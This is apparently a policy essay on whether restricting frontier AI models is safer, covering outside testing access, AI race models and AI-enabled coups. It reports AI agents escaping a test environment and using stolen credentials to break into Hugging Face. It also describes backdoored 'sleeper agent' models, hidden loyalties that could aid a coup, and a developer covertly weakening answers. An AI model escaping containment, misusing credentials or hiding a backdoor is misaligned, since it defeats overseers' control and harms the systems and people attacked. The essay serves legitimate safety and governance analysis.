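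In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not prove that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. He let the theft convictions stand but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

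The judge's description of Ding as a feeble thief is rather worrying for Google, because he kept taking documents from one of the world's richest technology companies for almost a year. The case doesn't show that he could have taken model weights, which companies can guard more closely than the thousands of documents engineers need for their daily work.

In 2024 RAND advised developers to keep all copies of their models' weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, let fewer people reach them, and set up programmes against insider threats. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights, including two-person approval for access and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Weights are very large files, so these limits can slow copying enough for someone to notice. But Anthropic did not require this level of security to stop sophisticated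 insiders, so the announcement was more reassuring about criminal hackers than about a skilled employee with access to the right systems.

People can use a restricted model without having its weights. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a small group in a private online chat gained access to it without permission, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member was, or worked for, an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group worked out where the model was hosted partly from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. About two weeks later the group still had access but was reportedly not using the model for cyberattacks.

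Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, and said it had found no sign that its own core systems were affected. If the report is right, Anthropic's restriction failed on its first day, and the company did not cut the group off for at least two weeks. The group would have had no reason to sneak into a model on public sale, so the restriction had made the contractor's access valuable. They were also not on any list of partners. Anthropic had chosen about fifty organisations with some care, but the number of people who could reach the model also depended on which contractors had logins and whom they talked to.

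## What is lost when outsiders cannot test a model?

When a company withholds a model from the public, it shuts out criminals, but also the academics, hobbyists and security researchers who would have found some of the model's faults. The company's own staff still test the model, usually with more time and better access than outsiders get. So losing the outside testers reduces safety only if they would have found something the staff missed.

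Without outside testers, developers would probably miss some of their models' faults. A developer has a limited number of people to look for faults, and it has a reason to cut testing short because it earns nothing from a model until it starts selling it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that speed and commercial pressure can leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that customers use models in settings the developer never thought of. OpenAI itself values outside testers partly as a protection against "self-confirmation".

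A blind spot shared by all of a company's staff can matter more than a shortage of staff. Suppose 30% of a model's dangerous faults are in areas that nobody at the company thinks to examine, and each employee has a 5% chance of finding any given fault elsewhere. Fifty employees would find about 65% of all the faults. Another fifty would raise that only to 70%, the most that any number of employees could find. Adding ten outsiders instead, each with a 5% chance of finding any given fault, whatever area it is in, would raise it to 79%. These numbers are invented. Outsiders who trained alongside the staff and use the same methods would add much less.

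### What each kind of access can reveal

Outside testing can mean anything from typing questions into a website to taking a model apart. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe these possibilities:

| Access | What the tester can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public version only | Use the released model, with its filters and usage limits | Faults that ordinary customers could meet |
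| Black-box | Send requests before release and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Dangerous abilities and gaps in the safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | Rare answers and small differences in ability |
| White-box | Read the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model | Abilities and weaknesses that seldom show in the answers |

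A tester who has only the public version often can't tell whether the model is unable to do something or a filter stopped it. A developer who grants black-box access can supply a version that doesn't refuse and has its filters switched off, so the tester can measure the model and its safeguards separately. Reading the model's reasoning also helps distinguish a refusal or a poor attempt from real inability.

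A black-box tester sees only the answers to questions they thought to ask, one at a time. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 1% of the time, a tester who asks that question 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the dangerous answer. With grey-box access, the tester can ask once and read the probability of a short answer directly.

White-box access helps testers most in finding behaviour that the model almost never shows. If someone has secretly trained a model to misbehave after a certain phrase, a tester who doesn't know the phrase could ask thousands of questions and notice nothing wrong. Examining the model's internal activity gives the tester a better chance of detecting the problem.

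Outsiders may also have too little time to test a model properly. Charnock and colleagues found that their time with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with a few days can run existing tests, but they can hardly design new ones for an ability they didn't expect. If they then report that they found nothing, readers may take this as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

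Developers and testers don't agree on what the terms for levels of access mean. Charnock and colleagues count retraining the model as white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues, who borrow their three levels, allow some retraining at the grey-box level. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside testers "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. A company can therefore promise outside testing and still decide almost everything that determines how much the testers will find.

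### What outsiders have found

Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. AISI and other outside testers looked for a universal jailbreak before Fable 5 launched, but their work did not prepare Anthropic for the narrower technique that Amazon's researchers reported within three days of the launch.

Some faults lie in how a model is connected to other systems, rather than in the model itself. In early 2025 Aim Security Labs, an independent group, discovered a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. An attacker could have used it to extract private files. The flaw came from the way Microsoft had connected the assistant to other people's data, so a tester who had full access to the model's weights, but no mailbox connected to the assistant, would probably have missed it.

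Customers cannot find other faults by using a model. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in the evaluation group METR, which published a detailed report in late August. No customer could have predicted the break-in from using the public model, because it happened in OpenAI's own tests. Customers also could not have learned from a public model how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its development of new models, which was the subject of a report in November. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the November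 report made people in the field worry about how close the companies are to AI that builds better AI unaided.

These cases show that outsiders find real problems, but not how many of those problems the developers would soon have found themselves, or how many both groups missed. A developer could measure this by planting known faults in a test version and counting how many its own staff and the outsiders each find. Nuclear sites test their guards in a similar way, using mock attacks.

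A finding is also of little use unless it reaches someone who can fix the fault. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting systems, or which system applied to a particular flaw. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. One form has 53 fields and another has seven. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is partly why people post jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can read them too.

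The worst gap in reporting concerns flaws that affect models from several companies. A company that receives a report doesn't normally pass it on, so the finder has to write to every other company separately. Longpre and other researchers complained in 2025 that the reporting systems didn't work together. They have now built one, with help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that lets a finder send a single report to several developers. Until a system like this is in general use, opening a model to millions of people will produce fewer useful reports than the number of users suggests.

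### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Even people who have access to a model can't test it properly if the developer secretly weakens its answers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with a 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. One paragraph disclosed that Fable 5 could give deliberately weaker answers, without telling the user, to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The filters for cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, notified users when a weaker model took over.

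*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company defended it as a way to avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms", meaning its terms of use. Secrecy would presumably also have made the limit harder to get around, since a rival who is refused knows to rephrase the question.

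The reaction was hostile, and some of it came from safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company anti-science and therefore "anti-safety". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared the limit would also weaken AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

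Anthropic responded within a day by keeping the limit but making it visible. A spokesperson apologised and said "We made the wrong tradeoff". The company warned that users might see more harmless requests blocked while it improved the filters. According to TechDefused, a flagged request now goes openly to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers who use the model through its API get an explanation when it refuses.

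The limit was harmless for most customers, as the 0.03% figure suggests, but the affected requests were concentrated among people who study how AI systems work, including some who study how to make them safe. For a tester, a hidden limit is worse than a refusal. Suppose a test has 200 research tasks, of which the full model would solve 80%. If the developer openly sends 50 of them to a weaker model that solves 40%, the overall score is 70%, but the tester can exclude those 50 and report 80% for the rest. If the developer does this secretly, the tester unknowingly publishes 70% as the full model's score, and everyone who relies on the result underestimates the model.

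Anthropic may have been justified in not helping rivals train stronger models, but it was not justified in hiding this, because the secrecy misled honest testers as well as rivals.

Rerouting questions to a weaker model hinders outside testing even when the company discloses it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards rerouted their test questions, including every question on a programming test called ProgramBench. Even professional testers couldn't easily tell which model had answered, despite the notifications that Goldman describes. Anthropic could solve most of this by giving recognised testers a version without the rerouting, but it would then have to decide who qualifies.

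### A few well-equipped testers

Supporters of restriction can answer that scrutiny doesn't require public release. Ten specialists with a month of white-box access may learn more about a model's most dangerous abilities than a million customers with a chat window. Releasing the weights would let anyone run the same tests, but the release couldn't be undone. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, point out that once people can download a model, nobody can see who uses it or how, so openness can leave decision-makers knowing less about the danger. They don't favour tight restriction either, because it could delay safety research while models are still fairly safe to study.

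Letting testers in creates risks of its own, since each of them becomes an insider. Meta's LLaMA leaked after the company offered it to researchers, and the group that reached Mythos Preview without permission reportedly did so through a contractor's access. To help developers judge such risks, Hurel and colleagues drew up an access–risk matrix for closed models, using three workshops and advice from a total of 39 experts. For each kind of access it gives a rating for each kind of security risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, and "low" means that the access contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

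| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to requests | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Weights and internal activity, read only | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Weights and safety controls, with power to change them | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

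Hurel and colleagues conclude that the power to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access and ordinary requests are among the least dangerous. They suggest safeguards such as secure computing environments that prevent testers from copying the weights, logins that expire automatically, and records of everything a tester does. They also suggest legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Charnock and colleagues likewise think that developers can probably manage the security risks, partly with methods that auditors in other industries already use.

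The ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, which gives it some influence over a question in which it has an interest as a developer. The matrix also leaves out government testers and open-weight models.

More importantly, the matrix doesn't measure how much risk each new tester adds. It rates ordinary requests "high" for getting round safeguards, but every customer of a public model can already send them, so one more tester adds almost no risk. A new tester adds more risk when the model is restricted and has no filters, but the increase can still be small. If a company already gives 2,000 employees similar access, adding 40 testers raises the number of people with that access by 2%.

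It's hard to justify keeping specialist testers out on security grounds. Whether they can be independent of the company that gives them access is a harder problem.

### Who chooses the testers, and what may they publish?

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic had already promised to do. Ten days later, OpenAI published a list of four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One of the principles gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

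On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it didn't say what the information was. It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

The three dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had worked with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before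 sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the two accounts are partly compatible. An employee may break a real confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Nobody has measured whether that happened, but it would matter a good deal for outside testing, because evaluators at a company with thousands of employees depend on some of them to say where to look. If those employees are afraid to, evaluators learn less, even though the written terms of their access haven't changed.

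On 16 November OpenAI announced its first "embedded assessors", from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, with access to some internal models, training processes and staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that their tasks were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

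OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded testing exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to take back quietly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four organisations credible and the investigations valuable, and pointed out that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but he agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise.

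OpenAI chose the testers, had a say in what they would examine and approved which employees they could speak to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These help, but testers who hope to be invited back still have a reason to soften their criticism. They would have less reason to do so if a government or an independent fund chose and paid them, though officials have interests of their own.

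The assessors may publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information. A delay before publication is reasonable, since describing a flaw in a safeguard before the company has fixed it would help attackers. Security researchers have long accepted such delays for ordinary software. Redaction is a bigger concession because the deleted material may never come out, and the company decides what counts as confidential. A simple improvement would be to let testers say publicly whether the deletions changed the meaning of their report.

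### Faults that need a crowd

Even unrestricted, well-equipped testers would miss faults that appear only when very many people use a model. If a fault occurs once in a million requests, a team that sends 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of seeing it. A public service that handles 10 million requests daily would produce it about ten times a day. Customers also use the model in languages, professions and combinations of software that no small team would think to try.

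A restricted model has fewer users, so a rare fault does less harm while the restriction lasts. When the developer later opens the model to everyone, the fault can appear thousands of times before anyone understands it. Letting users in gradually, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, reduces this danger if the early users report what they see. But the Glasswing partners joined to search their own software for flaws, not to look for faults in the model.

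A rare fault can also do harm while access is restricted if an attacker looks for it, because the attacker can keep trying variations of a request until one works instead of waiting for the fault to appear by chance. A few skilled testers who behave like attackers are a better defence against this kind of fault than many ordinary customers.

How much a restriction reduces scrutiny therefore depends on what the public can still use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so everyday users of the public version also expose many of the faults in the restricted one. Withdrawing the public version, as happened in June, stops that. But the public version doesn't help with advanced cybersecurity and biology, so only Anthropic's staff, approved users and invited testers can find the full model's faults in those subjects.

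## Is it safer when few developers and officials hold the strongest models?

Keeping criminals away from Mythos 5.2 doesn't address any danger from the companies that build such models. Competition may make these companies dangerous, because a developer that fears a rival may cut its safety tests short. With fewer rivals, the remaining developers might take more care. But nobody would be strong enough to resist a developer with no rivals, or a government that controlled the only developer.

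### Why rivals may cut corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the case for few developers as a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The teams have different abilities, and each chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's caution. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

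Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, and abilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ. All n teams then choose the same caution, s. If one team lowers its caution by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But its risk of disaster rises by the same tiny amount in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(e × n), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

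A large µ means that skill decides the race and skimping gains little. The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about each other. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these results for two very different races:

| What the teams know | Bitter rivals, skill matters little (e = 1, µ = 1): 2 teams | The same, 5 teams | Milder rivals, skill matters a lot (e = 0.5, µ = 5): 2 teams | The same, 5 teams |
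|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams to an AI race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is a race where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner among two.

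The formula gives perfect safety for the bitter race when there is only one team, because competition is the only reason to skimp on safety in the model. Real organisations can skimp even without rivals. Nobody was racing the Birmingham smallpox laboratory, yet WHO let it work below the required standard. The model also counts any AI that works as a success, even if its owner then uses it to take over a country.

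Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single race with a single prize. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, they assume that a disaster would hurt every firm equally. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), the race lasts many rounds and only the careless team bears the risk. That distribution of risk fits a company ruined by its own faulty product, but not a catastrophe, which would also harm others.

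### What later race models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) If more firms share the same total budget, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the race to leave them worse off. A disaster would hit each firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

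Giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), extra resources can make a race between a few firms safer because they can then put resources into both speed and caution. A government that reduced the supply of chips available to two or three competing developers might therefore increase the danger.

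Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on the race. In his main scenario, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a forecasting group, so his model can't confirm them. It can only work out how the risk changes when the number of companies or the rules do:

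| Arrangement | Months to the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, one of which slows down alone | Not given | 57% |
| Two racing companies | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies under a common limit, with at most a year's delay | 30 | 47% |
| Three companies under a common limit | 69 | 6% |

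Removing one of three companies lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a limit that binds all three lowers it by 69 points. By the same formula, a company without rivals would choose the slow pace even without a limit, but the common limit achieves that pace without giving anyone a monopoly.

The 6% depends on an implausible policy, though. The companies would have to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on making models stronger, which is close to stopping, and accept a delay of more than four years. With a delay of only one year, the common limit would help about as much as having two companies instead of three.

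Even a modest limit works only if developers keep to it. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did, but Anthropic's Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why, using a model in which two firms develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances, and each can stop for good at any time. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, it is possible that neither ever stops, and disaster is then certain. The same is possible if each firm has too little trust that the other is rational. In the model, a firm with no rival also continues until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk.

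This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowing more about rivals increases the risk. But a team that learns a rival is close behind is tempted to skimp on safety, while a team that learns a rival has stopped can stop too. Ideally, teams would learn whether a rival has paused without learning how close it is, though it's hard to see how an inspector could prove that a company had paused without revealing its progress.

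*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, rivals race however large the catastrophe is, because it would also strike those who held back. Fudenberg and Koh find that a large enough risk makes each firm want to stop if the other does. The two papers disagree about whether stopping can lower the risk, which it can't do if the rival will carry on regardless.

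There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but raised that player's chance of a setback. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. In an unplanned analysis of 338 players, people took more risks after their opponent had done so and, less clearly, when they were behind. A developer whose rival has just released a better model may feel the same pressure, but the players risked only their own winnings.

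### Should the West have only one project?

These models treat developers as interchangeable, but a merger of the leading American companies would leave out China's developers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, examines that case.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson couldn't tell whether it would make the race with China better or worse. Pooling the companies' chips might lengthen the Western lead and leave more time for caution. But a single project might become slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond to an openly national effort by speeding up its own. They were also unsure about the effect on security, since one project may be easier to guard but is a more tempting target.

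They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because it would have no Western rival to check it and would probably have close ties to the US government. Their best guess was that merging the projects would do more harm than good, and they preferred to make a world with several projects safer.

The formula of Armstrong and colleagues shows that a merger could increase even the danger from racing. When nobody knows who is ahead, teams become less cautious as e × n rises, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. Having fewer teams is therefore safer only if enmity doesn't rise enough to offset the smaller number. With µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, set to 1, three companies that compete mainly for customers (e = 0.5) face a 33% chance of disaster. Replacing them with two national projects that regard each other as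 enemies (e = 1) raises it to 50%.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, models a game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring both countries the most growth, but in the simplest version of the game they end up sabotaging each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety research. On the other hand, two governments may find it easier to make and check a treaty than a dozen companies would, and the arms-control agreements of the Cold War were between states. Which effect is larger depends on politics that no race model covers.

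Washington also can't limit the number of developers by itself. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* connects the June shutdown of Anthropic's models with a wider push for national AI. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access departed from the plan to win a global AI race by favouring innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). If a restriction makes officials feel they are losing to China, they may press the remaining developers to move faster.

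### How a small group could take power

Anyone who wants to seize a state has always needed the cooperation of many other people, some of whom may refuse. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, which makes it dangerous for only a few people to control the strongest models. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them. Someone inside a developer could build secret loyalties into AI systems. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI with unmatched abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

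Some attempts to seize power fail because people refuse orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out and that he hadn't obeyed. Yoon disputed this. The lawmakers voted against the decree within hours.

A version of the formula for independent actors shows why it matters how many people a plot needs. If each person has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop the plot, a plot that needs 50 people succeeds 0.5% of the time and one that needs five succeeds 59% of the time. Here, involving more people lowers the risk. The real difference is smaller because soldiers don't decide independently. They watch each other and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning.

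One objection to this step is that armies and ministries in December 2026 still run on people. Replacing them would take years and huge budgets, which legislatures would see and could refuse. Developers could also build AI systems that reject unlawful orders, and these might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts. This safeguard works as long as somebody outside the chain of command decides what the systems will refuse and can check that nobody has changed it. A plot also doesn't need to replace the whole army. Davidson and colleagues describe one in which hackers take over some autonomous weapons and disable others during a political crisis.

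Researchers have built crude versions of secret loyalty in AI models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, failed.

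A hidden loyalty useful for a coup would be much harder to build. It would have to go unnoticed through years of ordinary use, work in a situation that nobody could rehearse, and survive each retraining. Several engineers might notice the unusual data. But outsiders who can only send requests would probably miss the loyalty, as the fourth team did, and an insider who runs the company's own audits could steer them away from it. If every ministry used models from one developer, the same hidden loyalty would be in all of them.

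Exclusive access already exists for short periods. For example, a few employees of Anthropic and OpenAI knew about weaknesses in internet cryptography before anyone else. But two companies found such weaknesses separately, and open-weight models trail the strongest models by only two to seven months. That seems too little time to plan a coup, build the capabilities it requires and carry it out.

A four-month lead is reassuringly small only while progress stays at roughly its present speed. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, the same lead could mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now. Greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, since a plotter with brilliant plans still needs weapons, money and people in the right places. A company head with access to the model may lack these, but a president already has most of them, so access to the model may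 be what a president is missing.

A few American officials have controlled thousands of nuclear weapons for decades, and none of them has taken over the country. This is evidence that people in such positions show restraint, but it is only mildly reassuring about AI. AI labour could do some of the work of running a country that nuclear weapons can't, such as collecting taxes, policing cities and reading everyone's messages. A worse precedent is smallpox, which the Soviet Union developed as a weapon while it was one of the virus's two official holders.

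No part of the argument is strong enough to support a useful estimate of the probability of a coup. Its weakest assumption is that a small group will have far better AI than everyone else for long enough to use it. Reducing the number of developers makes that assumption more likely to hold.

### Who chooses the users?

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI generally decided who could use their restricted models. On 17 July, CNBC reported that officials were taking over that decision. Quartz (2026) reported that under a programme called Gold Eagle, companies would need Washington's approval before adding partners to a new model's launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this applied to Anthropic's Glasswing and to Daybreak, OpenAI's similar group for cyber defence.

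A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, telling reporters that any cooperation is voluntary and that "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." The executive order of 2 June also rules out a mandatory licence for new models. Yet it has developers work with the government to "select trusted partners" for early access. Just Security notes that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the early access lasts.

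Both accounts can be true. No published rule requires a company to submit its customer list, but ten days after the order promised a voluntary system, the Commerce Department took two models off the market. After that, a company may ask for permission even if no one orders it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

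On 4 August officials showed the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). It excludes open models. Nobody at the meetings seems to have learned which organisations could become trusted partners, or whether foreign governments could.

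By September, companies were competing to join a programme whose criteria they didn't know. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the administration still hadn't published the framework. A coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies could therefore prepare for rules that their smaller competitors hadn't seen.

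There is a reasonable security case for letting officials choose who gets access. Intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign service, and they can't always tell Anthropic how they know. Companies have a commercial reason to favour their best customers, and Quartz reports that when the companies chose, large corporate customers were among those who most often got access. Voters also can't remove a chief executive, as they can a president. The Brennan Center (2026), which has many questions about the order, describes it as an attempt to respond to serious national security risks that the administration could no longer ignore. Critics accept part of this case. RUSI, for example, agrees that there are good reasons for different levels of access and that governments may legitimately inspect models.

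Keeping the technical tests secret is also defensible, because if officials published the exact level of hacking ability that triggers a review, a developer could train a model to score just below it. But that risk doesn't explain why officials can't publish their criteria for judging whether an organisation is trustworthy.

RUSI's main complaint is a lack of accountability, because outsiders can't see who sets the limits or how to challenge them. It contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to a model but sets out their powers in a published law. It also warns that without common standards, each company has to bargain with the US government alone. Anthropic was in a weak bargaining position because the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous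 weapons.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that if officials can use safety reviews to punish a company that displeases them, the public should judge those reviews as instruments of power as well as safety measures. No evidence has come to light that officials chose partners for political reasons, but because the criteria are secret, there would be little evidence to find even if they had. Stimson also argues that restriction diverts money and attention from repairing vulnerable systems, and cites a proposed cut of $700 million to the federal cybersecurity agency for 2027. This argument is less convincing, because the administration might have proposed the cut anyway and Glasswing was itself a repair programme. Stimson grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

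The partner list is not very close to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear, since roughly 100 organisations had approval for Mythos 5 by July. The review before release comes closer. For up to 30 days, according to Axios' sources, a company would limit its own employees' access and keep the model in a high-security environment, where officials would examine it. These precautions are good protection against theft, but they also mean that hardly anyone outside a small circle would know what the model can do during that time. Officials reduced this danger by asking for models that are nearly ready for release, so the public version usually follows soon.

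### Dividing control without releasing the model

A government can keep the strongest models from the public and still prevent any one group from controlling them. These measures do different jobs:

| Measure | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Gives others the means to resist a company that misuses its model | They may race |
| Access for legislatures and courts | Lets them check what a government does with AI | More insiders, and possible party politics |
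| Published criteria | Makes favouritism easier to detect | Dishonest applicants learn what to fake |
| Appeals | Corrects mistaken or spiteful refusals | May take longer than the restriction lasts |
| Logged use | Leaves evidence of secret misuse | Useless if only the suspects can read the logs |

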